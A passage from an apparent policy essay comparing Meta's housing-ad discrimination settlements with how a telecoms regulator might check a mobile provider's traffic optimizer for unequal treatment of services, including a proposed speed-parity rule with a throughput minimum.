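Meta had already tried banning criteria under a 2019 settlement with fair housing groups, when it removed the options to target housing adverts by protected traits and changed a tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's customers. Imana and colleagues write that an outside audit still found demographic bias in the changed tool, and the 2022 settlement abolished it for housing adverts. The StreamOn ban was much easier to enforce because the criterion was a term in the customer's contract, not something software inferred.

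A ban can also get in the way of a better remedy. Advertisers cannot split their own budgets between men and women because Meta no longer lets them target ads by sex, though Meta could split the budgets for them. Similarly, a mobile provider has to know which connections are calls before it can check that it treats all calling apps alike. Meta used sex and race only to measure the results and kept them out of the controller's inputs, and a provider could do the same with the names of services.

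A published rule is the safest choice if the optimizer adds little. In the two-user cell, a rule of equal airtime would carry 23% less data than the unweighted optimizer did. The advertising equivalent would be to stop predicting relevance for housing and job adverts. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, written for the non-profit Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) recommends something close to this, with platforms asking users what they want to see and acting on the answer.

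A limit on the measured gap is the only one of these remedies that keeps the optimizer and still applies to it after every update. But Meta's percentages each covered four months, so a bad version could run for two weeks without being noticeable in the total. A provider whose controller retrains every night would need a much shorter period, and the kind of audit described earlier to check its counts.

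### Why traffic is harder to measure

The Fair Housing Act lists the groups it protects, so the Justice Department did not have to choose them. Net neutrality law protects all senders without naming any, so a telecoms regulator would have to choose which services to compare from among thousands, with new ones appearing all the time.

It would also need a benchmark. The settlement used the audience that the advertiser had asked for, but even that choice was debatable because it gives more weight to people who saw more adverts. If Meta's system shows one group more adverts overall, the benchmark includes that imbalance. Traffic logs have a similar flaw, because they reflect the old controller's decisions. More fundamentally, nobody can say how a full cell should divide its capacity between video and calls, because the two have different network requirements.

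The comparison is more reasonable between services with the same technical needs, which European law already requires providers to treat alike. A regulator could order, for example, that when cells are full, two video services must get speeds within 10% of each other in at least 90% of them, for customers with the same signal and plan. The order should cover only full cells, because averages that include quiet hours would hide a film that stalls every evening. It should also set a minimum. Imana and colleagues recommend requiring Meta's system to deliver at least as many impressions as an advert would get without it. A provider should likewise have to carry at least as much data as an even split would, because otherwise it could meet the 10% rule by slowing both its rival's video and its own to 2 Mbit/s.
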